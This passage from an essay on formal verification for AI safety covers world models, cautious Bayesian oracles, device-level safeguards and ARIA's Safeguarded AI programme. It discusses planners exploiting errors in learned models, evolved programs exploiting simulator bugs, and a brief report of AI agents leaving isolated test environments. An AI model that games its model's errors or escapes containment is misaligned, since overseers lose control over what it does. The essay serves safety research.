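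Developers can mix levels of rigour, for example by using a rigorous model of the hardware and a looser one of the people around it. This is sensible, but if the requirement depends on what those people do, a more rigorous hardware model adds little to the guarantee.

### Allowing people to do anything

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would amount to a general AI. They suggest modelling people nondeterministically instead, as the ACAS X proofs did with pilots. The verifier then has to check that the specification holds for everything the model lets a person do.

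This can work well when only people's movements matter. For example, a household robot might travel at up to 1 metre a second and be able to stop within half a second, in a home where people move at up to 2 metres a second in any direction. While the robot is stopping, the gap between it and a person can shrink by at most (1 + 2) × 0.5 = 1.5 metres. If the robot keeps checking the gap and always begins to stop before the gap falls below 1.5 metres, it never hits anyone while moving. The proof doesn't depend on where people want to go, but it does need a true limit on their speed, and a running child may exceed 2 metres a second. Raising the limit to 5 metres a second doubles the required gap to 3 metres, and in a small kitchen the robot would then hardly ever move.

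Advice is much harder to handle. If the model allows a reader to react to an answer in any way, it always allows a harmful reaction, so the verifier has to reject every answer, including a blank page. A useful model must exclude some reactions, and someone needs evidence that people never react in those ways. Ammann's early 2025 post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replied to Dickson, Hatfield-Dodds and other critics. A commenter asked how anyone would produce a sound overestimate of human psychology, or a specification that stops an AI system from exploiting it.

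Part of the answer is to avoid the problem by limiting where the framework is used. On the podcast, Ammann said that the framework is not suited to producing a verifiably safe chatbot, and that she was more excited about uses such as power grids and checking code. Goldhaber agreed, but added "not yet". He hoped to start with physical infrastructure and software and expand to other uses as better tools appeared. Even a power grid has operators, and Ammann accepted that its world model must include uncertainty where the grid meets people and other systems that nobody has modelled in detail.

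She also described how a model can be too cautious. A model of chemical toxicity could rate the toxicity of every substance as uncertain, and then nobody would make anything.

### Keeping several theories

Developers may have several plausible models and not know which is right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. If the committee averages its predictions, the majority can outvote that member. It is safer to act on the most alarming prediction from any theory that is still plausible.

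Plausibility here comes from Bayes' theorem. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which rises or falls according to how well the theory predicts the observations. For the household's valve, the figures might be these:

| Theory | Prior probability | Probability now | Chance of overflow at the next filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The valve is sound | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Its spring is worn | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
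| It is rusting inside | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.6 |

The average risk is about 1.4 percent. The cautious method ranks the theories by their current probability and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.05, the method keeps the worn spring (0.08 out of 0.98) but drops the rust (0.02 out of 1), so the highest risk among the kept theories is 1 percent. With α = 0.01, it also keeps the rust, and the highest risk is 60 percent.

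Bengio and colleagues prove when this figure is a safe upper limit. Let P be the prior probability of the true theory and δ the chance of failure that the developers will accept. If

α < δ × P,

then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays among those kept at every step, so the highest risk among them is never below the true risk. The observations need not be independent of one another. If the true theory is one of those with a prior of 0.25, then α = 0.01 is small enough for 95 percent confidence. With α = 0.05, the theorem supports a confidence of just under 80 percent.

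The result depends on P being greater than zero. If a burst main is going to flood the house but no theory includes one, the true theory has a prior of zero, and no positive α meets the condition. More data cannot correct this, because Bayes' theorem updates a prior by multiplying it, so a prior of zero stays at zero.

For independent observations, the paper notes a weaker result that applies when the true theory is not among those considered: probability concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. The closest theories are those that predict the observations best on average, and a rare event contributes little to that average. Such a theory may predict ordinary days very well but be badly wrong about burst mains. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to derive limits from partial explanations, so that no single theory has to describe everything correctly.

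The records from which the system learns about harm can also be wrong. Suppose one theory predicts when floods happen and another predicts when the float sensor records them. The two make the same predictions while the sensor works. If it sticks and a flood goes unrecorded, the second theory fits the data better, although the first is true. With a small enough α, the method will probably keep both theories until the first such failure. If the true theory also counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the system can then try never to tamper with it.

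Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated game. In each of 10,000 runs, an agent made up to 25 choices among ten options with unknown rewards, and a reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the run. A hidden string of ten binary digits determined the average rewards, so there were 1,024 theories. These had equal priors, and the true theory was always among them. With α near 0, the method rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but also most rewards. With α near 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as averaging the theories.

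For 95 percent confidence in this game, α has to be below 0.05/1,024, or about one in 20,000, which is at the overcautious end of the range. The guarantee therefore required overcaution even in a small artificial world whose true theory was on the list. The paper lists overcaution as an open problem, along with the amount of computation needed to calculate the probabilities and the errors of the neural networks that would estimate them.

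### Restricting the devices

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, reduce how much of the world anyone has to model. An AI system can do serious physical harm only through devices such as DNA synthesisers, drones and the chips that run AI programs. They propose that these devices check a formal rule before each action and act only with a proof or permission. If someone tried to release an engineered virus, the design program, the synthesiser and the drone would then each block the attempt.

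To prove that a synthesiser obeys its rule, engineers need a model of the synthesiser and of what attackers can do to it, but not of how an epidemic spreads. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said that by "provable" he meant that the laws of physics make the harm impossible. His example was a neural network that learned to add binary numbers. A program extracted the network's method as ordinary code, and a verification tool proved that the code adds all numbers correctly. As with Ladkin's greatest common divisor example, this proof needs no model of the surroundings. It supports the claim that verified code can replace some neural networks, but it doesn't test the claim about physics.

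Tegmark and Omohundro list the model-reality gap among their unsolved problems. They write that people can approximate any physical system as a computation, and that a key challenge is to limit the errors of this approximation for locks, motors and DNA synthesisers. They would also like proofs that a device detects every physically possible attack, and suggest sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation and electric and magnetic fields. The device would erase its keys or destroy dangerous material when it detected an attack. A list of sensors can be incomplete in the same way as a list of theories. The Rowhammer attack, for instance, needs only ordinary memory accesses. Dalrymple and colleagues cite such attacks as a reason to extend proofs down to the physics of memory chips.

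Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that theirs is the only path to controllable AI. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every structure that satisfies a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Because a computer has finitely many states, they conclude that if one of its safety properties has no proof, there must be a way to violate that property, and a powerful AI system may find it.

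This is correct in principle for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely, because checking every state would itself be a proof. If the description is incomplete, the lack of a proof shows only that *some* machine fitting the description is unsafe. For example, if a description of the water tank omits how fast the valve closes, nobody can use it to prove that the floor stays dry, even if the real valve is fast enough. Someone could prove it from a description that wrongly says the valve shuts at once, but the floor would still get wet. The theorem connects proofs with descriptions, so we still need evidence that the description matches the device.

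Their forecast about the proofs has held up better. In 2023 they expected AI systems to take over most of the work of program verification, and by late 2026 such systems had written millions of lines of proof about compiled code. Those proofs needed a model of a processor, which its makers document in detail, but nobody has a comparable document for a DNA synthesiser used by an attacker.

### Does uncertainty cover what nobody listed?

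Critics say the world is too complex for any adequate model. Dalrymple and colleagues first reply that the model itself should include uncertainty, as in the (1 − ε)ⁿ bound.

Whether this covers possibilities that nobody thought of depends on how the uncertainty is expressed. Assigning probabilities to a list of theories covers only the theories on the list. If engineers at Thule had divided their belief among missiles, aircraft, meteors and the atmosphere, they would still have left out the moon.

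Adding a theory called "something else" doesn't help much. It makes no definite predictions, so observations can't raise or lower its probability in any principled way. If developers give it a probability of 1 percent and assume that it always leads to harm, every action, including doing nothing, has a risk of at least 1 percent. Under the same assumption, the method that acts on the most alarming plausible theory would block every action for as long as "something else" stayed plausible.

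A limit on a quantity can cover causes that nobody has imagined. Suppose the tank's model allows an inflow of up to 3 litres a second because the pipe cannot carry more. The proof then covers a burst main, a faulty pump and anything else that raises the flow through that pipe. It doesn't cover a hose through the window, since that water never passes through the pipe. Engineers at Thule could likewise have allowed echoes from any object at any distance. That would have included the moon even if nobody had thought of it, but then no echo could have proved that missiles were coming.

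So the reply is good where developers can limit the total effect of all causes, as they can with a pipe or a robot's speed, but weak where they have to list the causes one by one. Nobody has proposed a comparable limit on what a persuasive text can lead people to do.

### Does a dangerous plan require a good model?

They also reply that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. But a model accurate enough for the system to find one plan that works may still be of little use for proving safety, because the proof has to cover every possible plan.

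A burglar can break into a building with 1,000 possible entrances by knowing about one unlocked window, but a guard has to be right about every entrance. If the guard's model is right about each entrance with probability 0.999, and the errors are independent, the chance that it is right about all of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The guard also needs a much higher success rate than the burglar, who can accept a plan that works half the time.

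The verifier checks proposed actions before they happen and can reject any whose effects are hard to predict, so the world model needs to be accurate only about the actions that remain. This is a better defence of the framework than the argument from dangerous plans, and it favours narrow systems with few permitted actions. The drawback is that any rejected action might have been useful.

The argument from dangerous plans doesn't apply to accidents. The braking software at Warsaw had no plan, but it contributed to a crash because its model of the runway was too simple.

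Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that a world model may be easier to understand than the AI system. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. But people invented those rules, so anyone who writes them down has a perfect model of the game, whereas no such rulebook exists for a hospital. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that only experience in each domain can show whether the world model or the AI system is easier to understand.

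### Are explicit assumptions more likely to be true?

Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every strategy for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model merely makes them explicit. They add that if nobody can model the world accurately enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably no other method can ensure it either.

Testing also relies on assumptions. In the paper's example, a self-driving car that covers a million miles without help probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only under similar conditions. Those conditions may change as other drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them.

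Testing and proof rely on different assumptions. A technician who fills a real tank will discover that its valve is slow even if she never suspected it, because she is testing the valve itself and not a description of it. She has to assume that the valve will behave the same way tomorrow, while an engineer with a proof has to assume that the description includes everything that matters. Each method can expose some of the other's mistakes, which is a reason to use both, and Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a portfolio of methods.

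Stating an assumption explicitly lets other people look for errors in it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect regulators and the public to challenge a developer's stated assumptions, as they can in other safety-critical industries. But a stated assumption can still be false, like the one behind the SP1 theorem about jump instructions, where it took tests to expose the bug.

This benefit requires a world model that people can read. The paper suggests, among other things, having language models write world models as programs, which experts would then audit. The evidence that Tolmach and Klaus collected is discouraging, since AI-written models of software often disagreed with the real code. The researchers could compare each of those models with the code, but someone auditing a model of human physiology would have no source code to compare it with.

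Engineers can also check explicit assumptions during operation. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring for signs that the world model is wrong, keeping a backup system that can take over, and approving an AI system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. In the comments on Ammann's reply, a critic called monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. But the guarantee is conditional. ModelPlex monitors a system because its proof holds only while the observations fit the model. The same critic also called "risible" the claim that anyone can build conservative overestimates that are still informative. This objection is harder to answer. Engineers have built such overestimates for tanks, robots and aircraft, but nobody has yet built one for a system that talks to people.

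## What changes when the verified system searches for errors in the model?

Developers usually measure a world model's error on a sample of ordinary cases, but an AI system that plans compares many possible plans and carries out the one with the highest predicted score. A plan can get a high score because the model is wrong about it, so the system can repeatedly run into the model's rare errors without detecting them.

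### From one in a thousand to almost always

Suppose a model passes a million plans as safe, but 1,000 of them are unsafe. A system that picks a plan at random will pick an unsafe one about one time in a thousand. If it instead picks the plan with the highest predicted score, the risk depends on whether the model's errors also affect the scores, which they often do. For example, a model that lets a robot pass through a wall also makes the route through the wall look like a shortcut.

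Assume that the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and that the model's errors add a fixed number of points to every unsafe plan:

| Points added to each unsafe plan | Chance that the top plan is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 20 | 82% |
| 30 | 99.9% |

In every row, the model is wrong about one plan in a thousand. The best safe plan typically scores about 99. The best unsafe plan would otherwise score about 82, but 30 extra points raise that to about 112. If the errors lowered the scores of unsafe plans instead, searching would be safer than choosing at random.

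The same thing can happen with the water tank. Suppose an optimiser uses the model in which the valve shuts at once to find the threshold that stores the most water without an overflow. In the model, every threshold up to 98 litres is safe. The real valve takes 2 seconds to shut, so thresholds above 94 litres are unsafe. These are only about 4 percent of the range, but the optimiser picks 98, and the tank overflows every time it fills.

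Decision analysts know a milder form of this problem, which occurs even when estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated. In one of their examples, three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate, and therefore the shortfall, is 0.85 on average. With a million such options, the average shortfall would be about 4.9. *Search or Scoring?* (2026), a study of robot planners, connects this curse with the way planners exploit errors in learned models.

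### A circuit outside its own description

A search that tests its candidates on real hardware can also find behaviour that engineers' models leave out. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit that a program designed by artificial evolution on an FPGA, a configurable chip. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 for the other. It had no clock, and each of the chip's cells responded within a few nanoseconds, roughly a hundred thousand times faster than the signals the circuit had to time.

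Thompson let the program use a 10 × 10 block of cells in one corner of the chip. The program began with 50 random configurations, loaded each onto the chip and measured how differently the chip responded to the two tones. It then copied and altered the better configurations to make the next generation. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit did the task without visible errors.

To find out which cells the circuit used, Thompson fixed their outputs at constant values and left each one fixed if the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells mattered. Some had no connected path through which they could affect the output. According to the chip's digital description, fixing their values should have made no difference, but it made the circuit perform worse. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling, but did not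 establish which.

The circuit worked over the range of about 10 °C in which it had evolved. When a light bulb heated the chip to 43 °C, or open windows cooled it to 23.5 °C, it began to make mistakes. Its measured performance also fell by about 7 percent when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip.

Every candidate ran on the real chip, so the search did not depend on a model that could be faulty, and the circuit did what Thompson wanted. The experiment matters for verification because a digital model that had worked well for human designers was wrong about this circuit. Such models normally stay accurate because human designers avoid arrangements in which logic gates stop behaving like logic gates, but the evolutionary program followed no such rule.

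### Simulators and learned models

Researchers who evolve programs and virtual creatures in simulators have long exchanged stories about candidates that succeed because of a bug. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents stories selected from 90 submissions and groups some under the heading "unintended debugging". Contributor Robert Feldt had evolved programs to brake landing aircraft. Some of them produced a force so large that it overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero, which counted as a perfectly gentle landing. These are selected anecdotes, so they don't indicate how often candidates succeed this way.

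Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, has the same problem when the system practises inside a learned model. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a learned model of a video game. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing in the model but not in the real game, where it survived no longer than an agent acting at random. Researchers now call this problem model exploitation.

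Recent experiments measure the effect by comparing a plan's predicted results with its actual results. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied planners that sample hundreds of action sequences, keep those with the best predicted results and sample again near them. On a task that required getting through a door between two rooms, the planner's best plan succeeded on 56 percent of the problems after 11 rounds of search, 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60, although the model kept predicting better results.

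The cause was a mistake in the training data. In the images the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions changed by only one. The model learned both rates and underestimated how far actions would move the agent. The planner's search exposed this problem, which an ordinary accuracy test had missed. When Tian and colleagues corrected the positions and retrained the model, the success rate after 30 rounds rose to 82 percent.

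In experiments on 13 combinations of model, task and planner, exploitation was common but not inevitable. In seven combinations, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 percent.

The method of search may matter too. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compares sampling with a planner that calculates which small changes to its actions would most improve the predicted result. In a simple maze, the second planner's predicted results improved but its real results did not. Sampling showed almost no gap between the two. Tian and colleagues also found that sampling lost no problems in this maze, so its good result there may be due more to the maze than to sampling.

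Some studies found little exploitation. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) reports that every planner it tested was too optimistic, but those using gradients were not clearly worse than those using sampling. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual rewards on the one task it analysed, probably because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. Nearly all this evidence comes from small simulated tasks. It shows that searching can expose errors that accuracy tests miss, but not how strong the effect would be for a far more capable system.

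### Defences that need a complete model

A sound abstraction would remove the problem because it allows everything the real system can do. Even an unlimited search would find no plan that is safe in the model but unsafe in the world. If the tank's model lets the valve take up to 2 seconds, the optimiser picks a threshold of 94 litres and the tank doesn't overflow.

But the optimiser also uses up the whole margin. If the valve actually takes 2.1 seconds, up to 4.2 litres enter after the triggering reading, and the tank overflows whenever that reading is above 95.8. A person who had chosen 90 litres out of caution would never have noticed the error. A conservative model protects against search only if it includes everything relevant. For Thompson's chip, the model would have had to let cells affect each other without a wire.

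The strongest form of the guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues want is a proof that covers every action, not only the likely ones. If a planner looks for unusual actions, such a proof is much better than testing, because it covers those actions too. But it does not help with the million plans. The model classifies all of them as safe, including the 1,000 unsafe ones, so those 1,000 would still pass a proof about every plan in that model.

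The list of possible actions is part of the model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents left test environments that the company had meant to keep isolated.

Developers could accept that the model has errors and limit their size everywhere. They cannot expect more from an imperfect model, as *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves. Suppose a system can vary its behaviour continuously, and the model does not rank all the possible behaviours exactly as they rank in the world. Then the model ranks at least one pair in the opposite order, unless all the behaviours are equally good in the model or all are equally good in the world. This remains true if the system considers only behaviours that are close to the best. The theorem doesn't show that the mistake is large, or that a search will find it.

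The paper also calculates how far ahead a system can plan before a serious reversal becomes possible. Let δ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for the next step, over all situations and actions. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the model and the world cannot disagree about a pair of behaviours by more than ε in both directions if the system plans fewer than about

√(ε/δ) steps ahead.

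For δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, this is 10 steps. Planning 100 steps ahead would require δ to be a hundred times smaller. δ is hard to bound because it is the worst error anywhere. An average over ordinary cases doesn't limit it, for the same reason that the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ needs an error rate that applies to the steps the system actually takes.

### Defences that can tolerate gaps

Limiting the search requires less knowledge of the world. If at most 1,000 of the million plans are unsafe, a system that draws ten at random and picks the best has at most a 1 percent chance of picking an unsafe one, however much the model inflates the scores. Jessica Taylor's 2016 proposal, the "quantilizer", chooses at random from the top-scoring plans, for example the top tenth. That tenth contains 100,000 plans, of which at most 1,000 are unsafe, so the risk is again at most 1 percent.

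This guarantee holds even if nobody knows what the model leaves out. But it requires a good estimate of how many of the original plans are unsafe, and people can estimate that only for plans similar to those they have already tried. It also reduces performance, since the average plan in the top tenth scores about 68, compared with about 99 for the best safe plan. A 1 percent risk is far too high when the possible harm is a catastrophe, or when the system chooses thousands of times a day.

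In practice, researchers stop searches early or keep imagined sequences short. For the two-room task, stopping at the best round gave 56 percent success instead of 39. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained robot controllers in a learned video model that sometimes showed a successful grasp when the real one failed. They started many of the imagined sequences close to the critical moment, so that errors had less time to build up, and updated the model as the controller changed. Together with a better video model, these changes raised average success from 40.5 to 69.5 percent in one set of tests, compared with 50.9 percent for an earlier method that trained in a learned model.

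Another common defence lowers a plan's score where the model seems uncertain. Developers often train several models and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. For the two-room task, a penalty based on five models raised success to 61 percent. Tian and colleagues reached 76 percent by training a small network to infer the actions behind the predicted movements, then penalising plans whose actions did not match. Even with this penalty, the final plan failed on 10 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

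Such penalties can work with an incomplete model, but only if something signals that the model is unreliable. Five models trained on radar data without the moon could all classify the moon's echo as a missile. It is also hard to know in advance how strong the penalty should be. *HaWMPO* (2026), which penalises unrealistic imagined sequences, got its best results with a penalty of 0.3 on two groups of robot tasks and a penalty of 1 on a third. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) notes that avoiding uncertain situations also limits what a system can learn to do.

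Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose repairing the model by having people compare two sequences of events generated by the model and say which is more realistic. Most people can see that a robot should not pass through a wall, even if they couldn't control the robot themselves. In a test on small mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6 to 97.2 percent, though a program that knew the true rules made the comparisons in place of people. The researchers aim to fix only obvious errors. A person would probably not notice a valve that closes half a second too quickly.

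The planner's failures can also guide repairs. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a learned model predicted that a robot arm would pick up a cube even when its grasp had missed. The researchers ran the planner, recorded what happened and retrained both the model and the planner. With one of their models, success on the harder tasks rose from 66.6 to 84.8 percent. They could not predict when new errors of this kind would appear. The method also needs failures to learn from, so it suits a robot arm much better than a system whose first serious failure could be irreversible.

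## Which safety claims about AI could be proved in practice?

Andrew Dickson's 2024 post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which also started the dispute over physics, considers threats such as engineered viruses, disinformation and loss of control over an AI system. Dickson expected no strong guarantees against them in the near term, mainly for four reasons:

1. Proofs are about symbols. At best they give guarantees about rough approximations of the world, over short periods.
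2. The threats are too complex to model. To judge whether a chatbot's answer will spread disinformation, a modeller would have to know who will read it, where they will repost it and what they will believe.
3. Nobody can measure the starting conditions. Scientists at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes of data.
4. AI will help too late. Dickson expected major help only from superintelligent AI, if it came at all.

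Dickson illustrates what proofs can do with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to check that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes about a fifth of the risk to programming, so removing every software failure would lower the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent. Software's share of the risk depends on the threat, however, and software faults can account for most of the risk when an attacker breaks into a computer over a network.

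### Did AI help come too late?

Dickson accepted that AI would probably help people find proofs, but doubted that it would help much with the earlier work of modelling and specification. In the discussion of the post, Steve Omohundro cited experts who expected AI systems to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. That forecast has held up well. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) lists recent machine-checked work, including a 91,000-line library about the gaps between prime numbers and 986,000 lines of economics written by language models. It also lists a new bound in an old problem about the zeta function, which an AI system found on its own. The proofs about 123 open-source libraries are further examples, and they concern software that people use.

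None of this required superintelligence. If attacks on software count as a significant AI threat, Dickson was wrong about when help against them would come.

The other three objections are as strong as before. A theorem in economics is about a model of an economy. Nearly a million lines of such theorems don't show that any of the models fits a real economy, and they don't provide any measurements of one.

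AI systems can write proofs quickly partly because a checker can quickly test each attempt. No comparably fast check exists for a model of how a virus behaves in the body. Researchers have to test it with experiments, which can take months however fast the computer is. AI may still improve such models, but the experiments would be the reason to trust them.

### Weights, world models and tools

Zac Hatfield-Dodds has maintained Hypothesis, a Python testing library used by about a million developers. He likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other approaches, but in *Formal Verification is Overrated* he argues that people expect too much of it in three ways.

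Some hope to prove things directly about a neural network's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Hatfield-Dodds says even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verification tools. Treating the computer's numbers as ordinary real numbers would simplify the work, but the results might not apply to the actual network. In the common 64-bit format, for example, adding 1 to 10,000,000,000,000,000 leaves it unchanged, so a proof that relies on x + 1 being greater than x can fail. Engineers can bound the rounding errors, but this makes the proof harder again.

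Others, including Dalrymple and colleagues, want a world model and a proof that the AI system is safe according to it. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this only moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the model matches the world. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that the problem moves, but they expect it to be easier to inspect in that form. Hatfield-Dodds would rather developers asked directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't happen. That approach also has a weakness, because somebody still has to think of each possible failure.

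The third hope is that people will use AI to write verified software instead of deploying general AI systems. Hatfield-Dodds supports writing such software, but he expects machine learning to remain better at some tasks, so people will keep using it for them. He also thinks that "tool AI", which only answers questions, is unstable, because a user can turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and having a robot carry that out.

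The objection about weights is the easiest to get around. Omohundro proposes that an untrusted AI system supply a design with a proof that the design meets the specification. A small trusted program would check the proof, so nobody would need to understand the network.

A related method suits a neural network that controls equipment. An AI system searches for a certificate, such as a barrier function, which assigns a number to every state of the equipment. If this number starts at 0 or below, never rises above 0, and is above 0 in every unsafe state, the equipment never reaches an unsafe state. Finding the function may be very hard, but a checker only has to confirm these conditions. Both methods still need a model of the equipment. Neither works for advice in plain language, because nobody has a formal specification of harmless advice.

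### Relying on tested rules

Omohundro answered the objection about symbols by saying that a proof can show that a design, such as a bridge design, follows rules engineers have already tested.

For example, suppose that a lorry with a weight of P presses on one point of a beam of length L, at a distance x from one end. The bending moment under it, which measures how hard the load bends the beam, is

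P·x·(L − x)/L.

The bending moment from a lorry of weight P on a beam of length L is never more than PL/4, its value when the lorry is at the middle. For a 10-metre beam and a 40-kilonewton lorry, the maximum is 100 kilonewton-metres. If a rule requires beams to withstand twice the calculated maximum, the engineer needs one that has passed a test at 200 kilonewton-metres. The proof covers every position of the lorry, the test shows that the steel is strong enough, and the factor of two allows for some rust and bad welding.

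This is a good argument wherever such rules exist. Engineers have built many bridges and learned from the ones that fell, so "bridges that follow the rules stay up" is a well-tested domain assumption. Nobody has a comparable record for new viruses or for AI systems that are more persuasive than people. Learning the rules from failures would also be unacceptable if one failure could kill millions.

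A commenter on Dickson's post who strongly favoured putting proofs into software argued that proving a program resists attack requires a model of that program, but proving it never harms any other system requires a model of those systems too. The commenter imagined an old database server somewhere on the internet with an undiscovered bug that a series of innocent-looking requests could trigger. No specification of the first program would rule out those requests.

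Omohundro's own aims were mostly about resisting attack. When another commenter asked whether he hoped to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, he said he was focused on infrastructure. He wanted software without security holes, hardware that does not leak secrets, and controls on the chips that run AI systems. People design these things, so they can design them in ways that make the proofs easier. He also wanted social mechanisms that resist manipulation, but proofs about those would need a model of people.

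The commenter pointed out that a hostile AI system could build its own equipment in a hidden place, outside any protected infrastructure. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem.

### Three promises about a DNA synthesiser

Much of the disagreement comes from treating different promises as one. A company that sells machines for making DNA could promise any of these:

| Promise | What someone has to model | Could anyone prove it? |
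|---|---|---|
| The machine refuses every sequence on a list | The screening program, its computer and the machinery it controls | Yes, for the machine as modelled |
| The machine refuses every sequence that is similar to a listed one by a stated measure | The same things, and a mathematical definition of "similar" | Yes, for the machine as modelled |
| The machine never makes anything harmful | All of that, plus cells, bodies, ecosystems and what people do with the DNA | No, unless it refuses every order |

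A program can refuse listed sequences without using any biology, because it only compares strings of letters. Proving that it does so correctly is easier than much of what AI systems have already proved about software. A regulator could instead let the machine make only approved sequences, as in the signature scheme that Omohundro described. In either case, people have to decide what belongs on the list, and the proof doesn't cover that decision.

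The proof about the program applies to the molecules actually produced only if the machinery makes nothing that the program has not approved. Dickson pointed out that a buyer can check the proof but has no simple way to tell whether it describes the machine in the room, which could have hidden changes to its circuit board. Dickson concluded that such guarantees would need intensive and continuous physical inspection. This is expensive, but inspectors know what to look for.

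A list alone would miss a sequence that differs from a listed one by a single letter. So the company might refuse any sequence that differs from a listed one by ten or fewer letters. For one listed sequence of 200 letters, this rule covers more than 10²¹ others. Nobody could test them all, but the rule is simple enough for a proof to cover every case.

However, the proof doesn't show that ten is the right number, or that counting letters is the right measure. The claim that sequences outside the limit are harmless is about biology, and it could be false even if the company has verified its program carefully. A wider limit stops more dangerous sequences but also more ordinary research.

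Proving that an AI will never make anything harmful is far harder. Dickson argued that the only precise way to predict what a new virus will do is to simulate it in a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a simplified cell with 2 billion atoms, but a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds thought that a proof of harmlessness would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He said that scientists cannot identify about 40 percent of the RNA in humans.

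One commenter called this a straw man, because nobody had proposed simulating whole bodies. The objection is fair for Tegmark and Omohundro, who wrote of synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, a claim that covers only the pathogens on a list. It is less fair for Dalrymple and colleagues. Dickson quotes their hope of showing that the risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative bound, which is a claim about harm, though it allows for some risk. They would not need to simulate every cell, because a cruder model would do if it overestimated harm. But they would need evidence that it does so for sequences nobody has made.

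### What ARIA chose to fund

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed. Its original plan was for a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand the consequences of another system's actions and keep it within agreed limits. As Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, described it, the programme had three parts:

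- Researchers would build a language and tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs.
- A single organisation would adapt leading AI models to build the world models, find the proofs and train controllers that are easy to verify.
- Other teams would apply the results to physical systems with software in them, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

Dalrymple acknowledged that a guarantee would depend on the world models, and wanted teams of people to audit them. The first part of the programme was meant to challenge the claim that nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. The hope was that success would persuade governments to agree to use the most advanced AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees.

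In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the second part just before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says the reason was the speed of progress in AI. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities the programme would have paid for were coming anyway. The £18 million set aside for this work went to the tools instead. Dalrymple wanted a verified firewall as an early demonstration, partly because researchers in information technology find out sooner whether something works.

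ARIA later dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications and moved that part of the programme to cybersecurity. According to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, progress in AI had refuted the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and the programme needed to concentrate on where the need was most urgent.

Nora Ammann then succeeded Dalrymple as director and published a new thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she says the programme also changed because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient. ARIA does not cite the difficulty of modelling the physical world as a reason for the change, so the change is not evidence that the programme tried to model it and failed.

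ARIA is still working on physical systems. Ammann plans to begin with cybersecurity, then move to distributed software, hardware and embedded devices, and later to energy, transport, supply chains and medical devices. Teams already working on physical applications are finishing their first phase. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

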